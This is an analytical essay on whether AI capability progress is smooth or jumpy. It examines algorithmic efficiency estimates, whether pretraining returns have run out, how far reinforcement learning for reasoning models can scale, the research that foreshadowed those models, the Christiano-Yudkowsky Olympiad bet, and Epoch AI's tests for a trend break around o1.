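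One commenter on the review objected that the experiments had tested only six techniques, when the field had produced more than 40. He listed fifteen from recent Chinese models, including an optimiser called Muon that he thought gave a twofold gain by itself. One of the researchers behind the experiments replied that they had meant to explain progress only up to mid-2023, and agreed that several later techniques were important. Their accounts also leave out reasoning training, which an estimate they cite puts at about ten times pretraining compute. The evidence for a few dominant inventions is therefore strongest for pretraining before 2023.

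Another commenter doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would mistake the transformer's growing lead for new inventions, because their data include models of similar size from different years. If later models were no better at the same size, the fit should show no progress. But he also said that compute and date rise together so closely that the results are very noisy. Byrnes reports that Anson Ho has since largely endorsed the newer study, including its main point about scale, with some reservations.

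If Byrnes is roughly right about core algorithms, small improvements would be a poor substitute for growth in compute. If compute stopped growing, core algorithms improving at 30 percent a year would sustain only about 11 percent of the former pace of progress, compared with 43 percent at Ho and colleagues' rate. Better data and RL would add to that, but the calculation supports the stall view more than the smooth one. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that limits on compute may also slow algorithmic progress, because many benefits of better algorithms appear only as training runs grow.

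### Large gains that arrive slowly

The transformer is a poor example of a sudden jump because its advantage also depends on compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the largest training scale of 2017, an LSTM would have needed about 91 times as much compute to match a transformer. By 2023, that figure had risen to 725 because training runs had grown. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the gain by 2023 therefore came in the six years after the transformer was invented.

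The other two-thirds could in principle have arrived at once. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate these researchers use, a 91-fold gain equals about three years of growth. That would be a noticeable jump, though far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. It would have required someone to train a transformer language model at the largest scale of the day as soon as the design appeared. In Ho and colleagues' data, the first decoder-only transformer, the type behind GPT models, dates from 2018.

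Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of progress by comparing halving times before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the differences at the other dates were slight. They didn't consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and their data were too sparse to detect a modest one. The difference at 2017 is consistent with the transformer having changed the rate of progress, but it could also be noise.

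The gain would have been more sudden if researchers had kept using LSTMs until 2023 and then switched at full scale. They would have gained the 725-fold advantage all at once, equal to about four and a half years of compute growth. If Gwern is right that LSTMs had stopped benefiting from more compute, the jump would have been even larger.

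## Whether pretraining returns have run out

In late 2024 people began to say about transformers what Gwern says about LSTMs, that extra compute no longer helped much. They could mean any of three things:

- The scaling law has failed, and larger runs no longer lower the loss as the formula predicts.
- The law holds, but the next multiplication of compute costs too much, or there isn't enough text to go with it.
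- The law holds and developers could pay for a larger run, but the same money currently brings more elsewhere.

Pretraining itself has stopped working only if its scaling law has failed. Even if the law holds, a shortage of money or text could hold progress back for years. If another method merely improves models more for the same money, developers have a reason to return to pretraining once that method gets expensive.

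### A law that holds while returns fall

People can easily confuse these claims, as the power law from the start of this account shows, with its illustrative exponent of 0.05. Suppose cost rises in proportion to compute and a $10 million run reaches a loss of 2.00.

| Cost of the run | Loss | Improvement on the previous run | Improvement per extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.00 | | |
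| $100 million | 1.78 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| $1 billion | 1.59 | 0.194 | 0.022 |
| $10 billion | 1.42 | 0.173 | 0.002 |

Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes a scaling law as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and a developer who plotted these four runs would see one. Each loss is 11 percent below the one before. An investor would see the last column, where the return on a dollar falls about elevenfold at every step. In general, if $C$ now stands for spending:

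$$\text{improvement per extra dollar} \approx \frac{bL}{C}$$

The loss $L$ changes slowly, so doubling spending roughly halves the return per dollar. This was equally true when enthusiasm for scaling was high, so poor returns per dollar can't show that scaling stopped working as before in 2024.

### From the press reports to GPT-5

*No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recounts how the doubts began. Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and leaks to the press described the same trend at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. We can't tell from an interview and leaks whether the scaling laws had broken down or the models had followed them and still disappointed the people who paid for them.

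In a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December, Sutskever predicted that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He expected data to run short, since computers keep improving but there is only one internet. The Chinchilla result implies that a run with 100 times the compute should use about ten times the text, so a developer could run short of text even if the scaling law held perfectly.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after pretraining it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports that many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. *GPT 4.5*, a set of technical notes, lists prices of $75 per million tokens (word fragments) read and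 $150 per million written, compared with $5 and $15 for the earlier GPT-4o.

The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as scaling predicts. The prediction is based on eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Training methods probably changed little in that time, so the differences between the models mostly reflect compute. The post starts from GPT-4 and extends the Llama trend to ten times the compute.

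This is evidence that the scaling law has not failed, but it is not decisive. The comparison uses benchmark scores and another company's models, and two years of better techniques may have improved GPT-4.5 enough to hide a weaker return on compute.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, a first for the series. Expanding the training that follows pretraining had become a cheaper way to improve a model. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, tripling the pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling the later training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new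 techniques, the extra $4 million was at least as useful as the extra $400 million. A developer could also keep later training at $2 million and match the old performance with only about $20 million of pretraining, although that tenfold saving is a rough figure that varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more problems to train on and more time, while rivals were taking its customers. OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimates in Transformer, it had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a run of $10^{27}$ operations, the next step in the old GPT series, would have occupied about half of them for three months.

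A smaller final training run also doesn't mean a smaller research effort. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. On the evidence available by the end of 2025, labs had given other work priority over pretraining for scarce chips, but nobody had shown that pretraining had stopped working.

### Pretraining in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that developers usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's base models, meaning models after pretraining and before RL. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data.

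The unit is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability, which is easier to picture.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
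| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects the next new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose score was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the past year's acceleration remarkable, and Raschka sees confirmation that pretraining never plateaued.

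Pretraining returns had probably not run out by 2025. The one much larger run between 2023 and 2025 lowered the loss, and the loss then fell steeply in 2026. Someone with only the figures for 2023 to 2025 might still reasonably have concluded that pretraining was finished.

Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that the test set is small. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some real progress after GPT-4. It wouldn't obviously explain the fall in 2026. Because the test consists of code, a training mix with more code could produce part of that fall without making the model much better at anything else.

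The figures also come with dates instead of compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training operations, and without it nobody outside OpenAI can test the scaling law. Suppose the loss has a floor $E$, because some of any text is unpredictable. The compute needed to go from loss $L_1$ to $L_2$ is then:

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

With an exponent of $b = 0.05$, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times more compute if there is no floor and about 1,060 times more if the floor is 0.40. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. Better algorithms and data could also have supplied any share of the gain. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed, and attributes a smaller part to AI doing research.

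Other developers have disclosed less. Microsoft ran MAI-2 through OpenAI's test, and it scored close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has released no comparable figure, and Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may prevent it from doing so this soon after going public. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, a year-old model, as the largest known, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, so developers have most likely stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate compute.

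A little more is public about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's public text collections, using each year's public training recipes. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs were about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's, so the ratio between the two gains may not hold at the frontier. Even so, developers can get much more from the same internet text by choosing and cleaning it better, so the amount of text on the internet is a poor guide to when data will run out.

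### How far reinforcement learning can scale

RL for reasoning started with almost no compute, so scaling it up was cheap at first. In 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate how long that could last. OpenAI had shown that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much compute, which almost certainly meant RL compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as good as o1, used roughly $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations for RL. That cost about $1 million and was a fifth of the compute used for its pretraining. The largest training runs of any kind used more than $10^{26}$ operations.

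If RL compute started at R1's level and grew tenfold every four months while the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, it would close the roughly 170-fold gap between them in about 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total compute. Epoch AI expected this slowdown by about 2026. It also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of compute, and that RL training might not carry over well beyond mathematics and programming.

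In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord is more pessimistic because he thinks each tenfold increase in RL also brings less. On the AIME mathematics contest, o1's score rose from roughly 20 to 80 percent when OpenAI let it use 100 times more compute per answer. A hundredfold increase in RL training raised its score only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, RL training needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute per answer.

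He extends this to the step between one GPT generation and the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier work by others suggests that using 1,000 times more compute when the model answers would give the same improvement. That is three tenfold increases, which he doubles to six for RL, or a million times more compute.

RL nevertheless gave large gains for little extra compute while it was a small part of total training compute. In the table, pretraining uses 1 unit of compute, and each row has ten times as much RL as the one above.

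| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord estimates that each step improves the model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens per answer. Early on, a step took 9 percent more training compute. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

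The factor of a million is the product of two rough exchange rates, and the slope comes largely from one company's results on one contest. The estimate also assumes a fixed training method, and a more efficient method would reduce the compute each step needs. The accounting in the table is much more reliable than the slope, because it holds however useful RL turns out to be.

OpenAI was still increasing RL in August 2026, when it paused such training for two weeks on models intended for release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company wanted time to meet its safety standards, so the pause is no sign of poor returns. Models kept improving through the year in which RL was expected to become expensive. But OpenAI's base models improved in the same months, and the company hasn't published how much compute it uses for RL, so outsiders can't tell how much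 of the improvement came from RL.

Ord wrote in November 2025 that the field might be losing its ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He thought so partly because he believed pretraining had stalled. If OpenAI's figures are sound, that reason is weaker, but his argument about how much compute RL needs still holds.

### Why reinforcement learning needs pretraining

RL for reasoning builds on the model's own successful attempts, so if every attempt at a problem fails, training has nothing to reinforce. Suppose a developer allows 64 attempts at each problem:

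| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |

A better base model moves problems from the bottom of this table towards the top before RL begins. For example, OpenAI decided to train models directly to use a chain of thought because GPT-4 could already use one productively. Pachocki regards RL mainly as a way to bring out abilities that pretraining has already created.

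Models also need much less compute to acquire knowledge through pretraining. Ord calculates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining, since a long attempt may reveal only whether the answer was right. Epoch AI therefore expected RL to work best where the pretraining text already covers the subject and a program can easily check answers. RL also helps pretraining, because once a reasoning model has solved a problem, its working becomes good training text for later models, which eases the shortage of data.

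In 2025 developers could use RL in place of a larger pretraining run, but over several generations the two complement each other. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said in a post that Transformer quotes that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". As RL grows more expensive, developers have less reason to neglect pretraining, and RL makes every improvement in the base model more valuable. But if base models stopped improving, RL would eventually run short of problems that were difficult but still solvable for the model, and progress from both would slow.

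### How much depends on an undiscovered method

Progress in 2026 seems to have depended very little on undiscovered methods. Developers already had pretraining and RL on chains of thought in 2024, and OpenAI's figures suggest pretraining contributed more in 2026 than in the previous two years. The argument from paradigm dependence fits 2024 and 2025 better, when OpenAI's base models hardly improved, apart from GPT-4.5, and most of its progress came from RL and longer reasoning.

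Discoveries may still matter in 2026. If new training techniques caused most of the fall in loss, OpenAI relied on discoveries within pretraining, though we don't know how many. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce an "avalanche" of such advances as early as 2027. He is speculating by analogy with mathematics, where answers can often be checked without a large experiment.

The premise could still come true because of the cost of compute. Top laboratories have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, partly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend much more on how fast the industry can produce chips and data centres. Annual investment is already approaching $1 trillion, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes. If compute growth slowed, pretraining would bring smaller gains each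 year even if its scaling law held exactly.

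## Whether reasoning models were foreseen

If progress in 2024 and 2025 depended on one discovery, it was RL on chains of thought. How discrete that discovery was depends partly on who foresaw it. Someone might have foreseen the method but not when it would start to work, or foreseen both but not how much it would add. The main research papers of 2021 to 2024 come close to describing the method, but they don't predict when it would work and give only rough figures for the size of its effect.

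### The parts of the method

RL on chains of thought needs an automatic way to check answers, a model that can reason in writing, and a training rule that reinforces reasoning that led to correct answers. Researchers had published versions of all three by March 2022, two and a half years before o1-preview.

Automatic checking came first. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level problems that the largest models of the time often got wrong. The OpenAI researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.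 Writing out the steps also helped, since a smaller model's score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent when it was trained to give its answer directly.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) showed that models could reason in writing without further training. With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K. Models that printed a row of dots in place of reasoning did no better than models that answered at once, so extra computation alone did not explain the gain. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either. The technique worked only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

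The training rule followed two months later. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write out its reasoning on many questions, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the cycle. They described this loop as an approximation to RL, with the following gradient (the direction in which training moves the model):

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

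Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the reasoning and answer that the model writes. The first factor is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so training makes successful reasoning more likely, and failures have no effect. This method, published in 2022, is the core of RL for reasoning models. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which appeared after o1, still builds on this loop.

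STaR's results would not have alarmed observers in 2022, though, and a sensible one would have expected more from prompting. On a test of common sense, a STaR-trained model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a model 30 times larger. On GSM8K it scored only 10.7 percent, while PaLM scored 56.9 percent with only a good prompt.

OpenAI came closer in May 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which trained a verifier on 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps. Using the verifier to choose among many solutions from a version of GPT-4 solved 78.2 percent of a sample of MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers, who included Sutskever, left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. They called training it with RL "a natural next step" but deliberately left it out of the study.

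*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took that step seven months before o1-preview. Its RL method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the strength of the push towards or away from that attempt is:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, eight attempts at a question give these values:

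| Correct attempts out of 8 | Push towards each correct attempt | Push away from each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 2.65 |
| 8 | none | none |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question, and unlike STaR it also learns from failures. Using the group's average also meant that DeepSeek did not need a second model to estimate how well each attempt should do. On a model with 7 billion parameters, GRPO raised the GSM8K score from 82.9 to 88.2 percent and the MATH score from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. These gains of about five points are useful, but they do not look like the start of a new era.

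### Why the date was hard to predict

RL works only if the base model already succeeds sometimes, and Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was too weak to start learning from its own solutions, even in arithmetic. A simple calculation shows how sharp this threshold can be. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each step is equally likely to be correct, and the model never corrects its own mistakes.

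| Chance that one step is correct | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

At 70 percent, a developer would need more than a thousand attempts on average to get one success to learn from, compared with eight or nine at 90 percent. Steady progress in base models can therefore make a useless training method practical within a generation or two, much as Yudkowsky's nuclear pile went critical after a slow approach.

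This suggests that someone might have forecast the date by tracking how reliably base models performed single steps and estimating when they would be reliable enough for RL to work. But that would have required knowing the necessary level of reliability in advance, and the small trials of 2022 gave little indication of what it was for hard problems.

### What people knew about the size

Better evidence existed on a related question, how much a model gains from more computation when it answers. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play the board game Hex. For every tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut the compute used during play by a factor of about 15 without losing strength. He had thought of play as using much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. *Broken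 Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to his results that also predicted how strength changed as the program searched more positions. The benefit of more computation during play was predictable, at least in one simple game.

In July 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for Epoch AI, extended the idea to language models. They estimated how much extra compute per answer would make up for a smaller training run:

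| Kind of task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100× | about 10× |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning | 100–1,000× | about 100× |
| Tasks where a program can cheaply check many attempts | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

Since a hundredfold saving amounts to about one GPT generation, they concluded that developers should already be able to make GPT-4 perform, at least on some tasks, like a model larger than any that existed. This was a very good forecast for 2023.

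Later data fit their first row. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on graduate-level science questions. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations needs about 1.6 million tokens to match a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations that uses 111,300, so a tenfold reduction in training compute requires about 14 times as many tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites both Jones and the 2023 study as reasons to see the move towards longer thinking as partly a continuation of earlier scaling.

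The 2023 study still fell short of foreseeing reasoning models in two ways. Of the five techniques it covered, chain of thought was the only one for which it didn't estimate the trade. It also considered how to get more out of a given model, whereas o1's developers trained the model to make good use of a long chain of thought. The rates in the table could be roughly right without showing how far that training would extend them.

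Villalobos and Atkinson also expected that companies would keep the cost of each answer low in their mass-market products, so more capable versions that used more compute would not be available at scale. About fourteen months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, but not to users of its free service. Customers proved willing to pay for longer thinking.

An older extrapolation missed by much more. Cobbe and colleagues calculated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80 percent of GSM8K problems with ordinary fine-tuning. In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) listed a score of 74.4 percent for PaLM, which has about one 18,500th as many parameters. That score came from having PaLM write out its reasoning 40 times for each problem and using the most common answer. Cobbe and colleagues had offered their figure as a reason to look for better methods rather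 than as a forecast, but anyone who had used it to forecast mathematical ability would have been badly wrong within a year.

### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano recorded the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits, and any year from 2022 to 2025 would count. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent. Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more, and Christiano used 16 for scoring.

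Both men, in other words, thought it would probably not happen. They agreed to score the result by how much more probability the winner had given to it:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit} \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

Yudkowsky would earn the first amount if an AI won gold, and Christiano would earn the second if none did. One bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to update less, since neither had thought carefully about the question.

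Other people were bolder. One commenter under the post estimated 30 percent, based on intuition. A new play-money market was at 58 percent until a trader who thought that was far too high bet it down to 40 percent. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a real-money bet made after GPT-4 came out.

Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes formal proofs, solved four of the six problems in 2024, enough for a silver medal. Christiano had said beforehand that silver would not change his mind. As late as mid-2025, the best general-purpose language models could solve only two of six problems from a similar American contest, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*.

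On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-level result. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei on the conditions: two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools, no internet and proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI had run the test itself, but Google also reported gold that week. Some doubt remained about the bet's wording, because Yudkowsky had at one point said "by end of 2025" and the bet required an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano preferred the stricter reading. The market eventually resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

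Christiano had also said that a gold medal would raise his chance of a hard takeoff from about 30 to 50 percent, because it would count against a "slow march of smooth ML scaling". That moves his odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that was not, which is slightly more than one bit of evidence.

He gave good reasons not to read too much into it, however. In 2022 there was no trend in Olympiad performance to extrapolate, and few people had invested in getting machines to prove theorems. By 2025 mathematics was one of the main subjects on which every leading laboratory trained its reasoning models. Christiano expects fast progress when a lot of money goes into a neglected problem, and he explained AlphaGo the same way. The bet shows that he underestimated how soon the money and the method would arrive. It is weaker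 evidence about whether progress can jump in a field where many people are already working.

The OpenAI model that won gold in 2025 was a reasoning model, and Wei stressed that it did not rely on a narrow method built for the task. But AlphaProof had reached silver-medal level a year earlier using a different method, so the 2025 gold doesn't prove that the outcome of the bet depended on a single discovery.

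### How quickly rivals followed

The speed of imitation is another clue to how discrete the discovery was. The table gives release dates and scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
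| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | Google | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 200 | 144.6 |

Three rivals had matched or passed o1-preview's score within six months, and Google took the lead in under seven. DeepSeek-R1 scored a little over halfway between o1-preview and o1. The scores are uncertain by a few points, and R1's 90 percent interval overlaps o1-preview's but ends just below o1's. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so R1's three-point gap to o1 amounts to about two and a half months of progress.

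That is far quicker than we would expect from independent rediscovery. In the earlier example of ten groups searching separately, the second group found the method 2.2 years after the first. Either the rivals learned a great deal from o1 or they were already close to finding the method themselves, and DeepSeek's case suggests some of both. It had published its RL method in February 2024, before OpenAI had released anything to copy. It may have lacked a strong enough base model. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which it had released only 25 days earlier.

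R1 also made the next round of copying easier. DeepSeek published its method, which was close to the simplest possible and based the reward on the final answer. It showed that developers could use a large reasoning model to train much smaller ones. Users could read the model's whole chain of thought, in which it checked its work and backtracked from mistakes. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success.

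OpenAI's real head start was probably longer than these dates suggest, because they count only from its first release. About fifteen months passed between the paper by Lightman and colleagues and the release of o1-preview, and outsiders don't know when in that time the method began to work. A company that had kept such a model private might have held its lead for longer.

### Ideas that looked as good at the time

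Tracing a successful method back to earlier papers makes it look more predictable than it was, because those papers also contain many ideas that led to much less progress or none.

| Idea | Why it looked promising | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Have a verifier choose among ever more solutions | With 100 solutions, it was worth a 30-fold larger model | Beyond 400 solutions, it increasingly picked wrong ones that fooled it |
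| Show the model the answer and have it reason backwards | It sped up learning in arithmetic | It raised STaR's GSM8K score only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent |
| Sample more varied reasoning to get more training data | It produced more correct answers | Many came from bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse |
| Reward each step instead of the final answer | It clearly beat rewarding the answer in 2023 | The reward models mostly failed on harder problems |

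The last row is the most informative. An earlier study had found little difference between the two kinds of reward on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues then compared them using a stronger model and much more human feedback, and found that rewarding steps worked much better. As late as June 2024, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) presented a method for producing the step-by-step labels without human help.

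But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing reward models of this kind typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. DeepSeek succeeded by rewarding final answers. OpenAI may have rewarded steps as well as answers in o1, so the idea was not necessarily a dead end. Still, a careful reader of the best evidence in 2023 would have bet on the more complicated method of rewarding steps, and been surprised that rewarding final answers was enough.

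The ideas in the table nonetheless all have the model write out its reasoning and use checked answers to decide which reasoning to keep. If a forecaster in 2023 had given each of six such variants an independent 15 percent chance of major success, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been about 62 percent. Real variants share many obstacles, so the true figure would be lower, but the forecaster could still have been much more confident in the general approach than in any one version of it.

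## Whether the arrival of reasoning models was a jump

Researchers had published the main parts of the method behind reasoning models by 2022, and rivals matched o1-preview within months of its release in September 2024. Capability could still have jumped with that release, because a method that people partly expect can raise scores abruptly once somebody makes it work. We can check by comparing the pace of improvement before and after the release.

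### Epoch AI's test

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures. Two were the ECI and METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI built the other two itself, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools.

The mathematics tests differ in difficulty, so Epoch AI put them on one scale with a formula of the kind that examiners use:

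$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right.

The researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure, where $y$ is the score and $t$ is time:

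| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump, change or both |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
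| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured the errors over the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated this. For the ECI, the first cutoff was in June 2024. To test the ranking of the curves, Epoch AI also dropped individual data points and prepared the data in four ways, for example using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and the broad conclusions held each time.

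Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single line for all models predicted best.

This is better evidence of an acceleration than of a jump. On each of the three measures, several smooth curves that bend upwards, with no jump, also predicted well. The reasoning split also depends on which models count as reasoning models, and Epoch AI decided that after seeing how the models had performed.

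The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers have concentrated their RL. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. WeirdML V2 could be an example, since developers have not trained models for a setting with so few attempts and no tools. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. Epoch AI also could not separate the effect of RL from that of longer thinking, because both were introduced at about the same time.

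### How far o1 stood above the trend

We can estimate the size of the jump from the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, scored 130.0. Models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year, so the expected best score twelve weeks later was about 131.4. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6. By AI Impacts' formula, that put it almost a year ahead:

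$$\frac{136.6-130.0}{6}-0.23 \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

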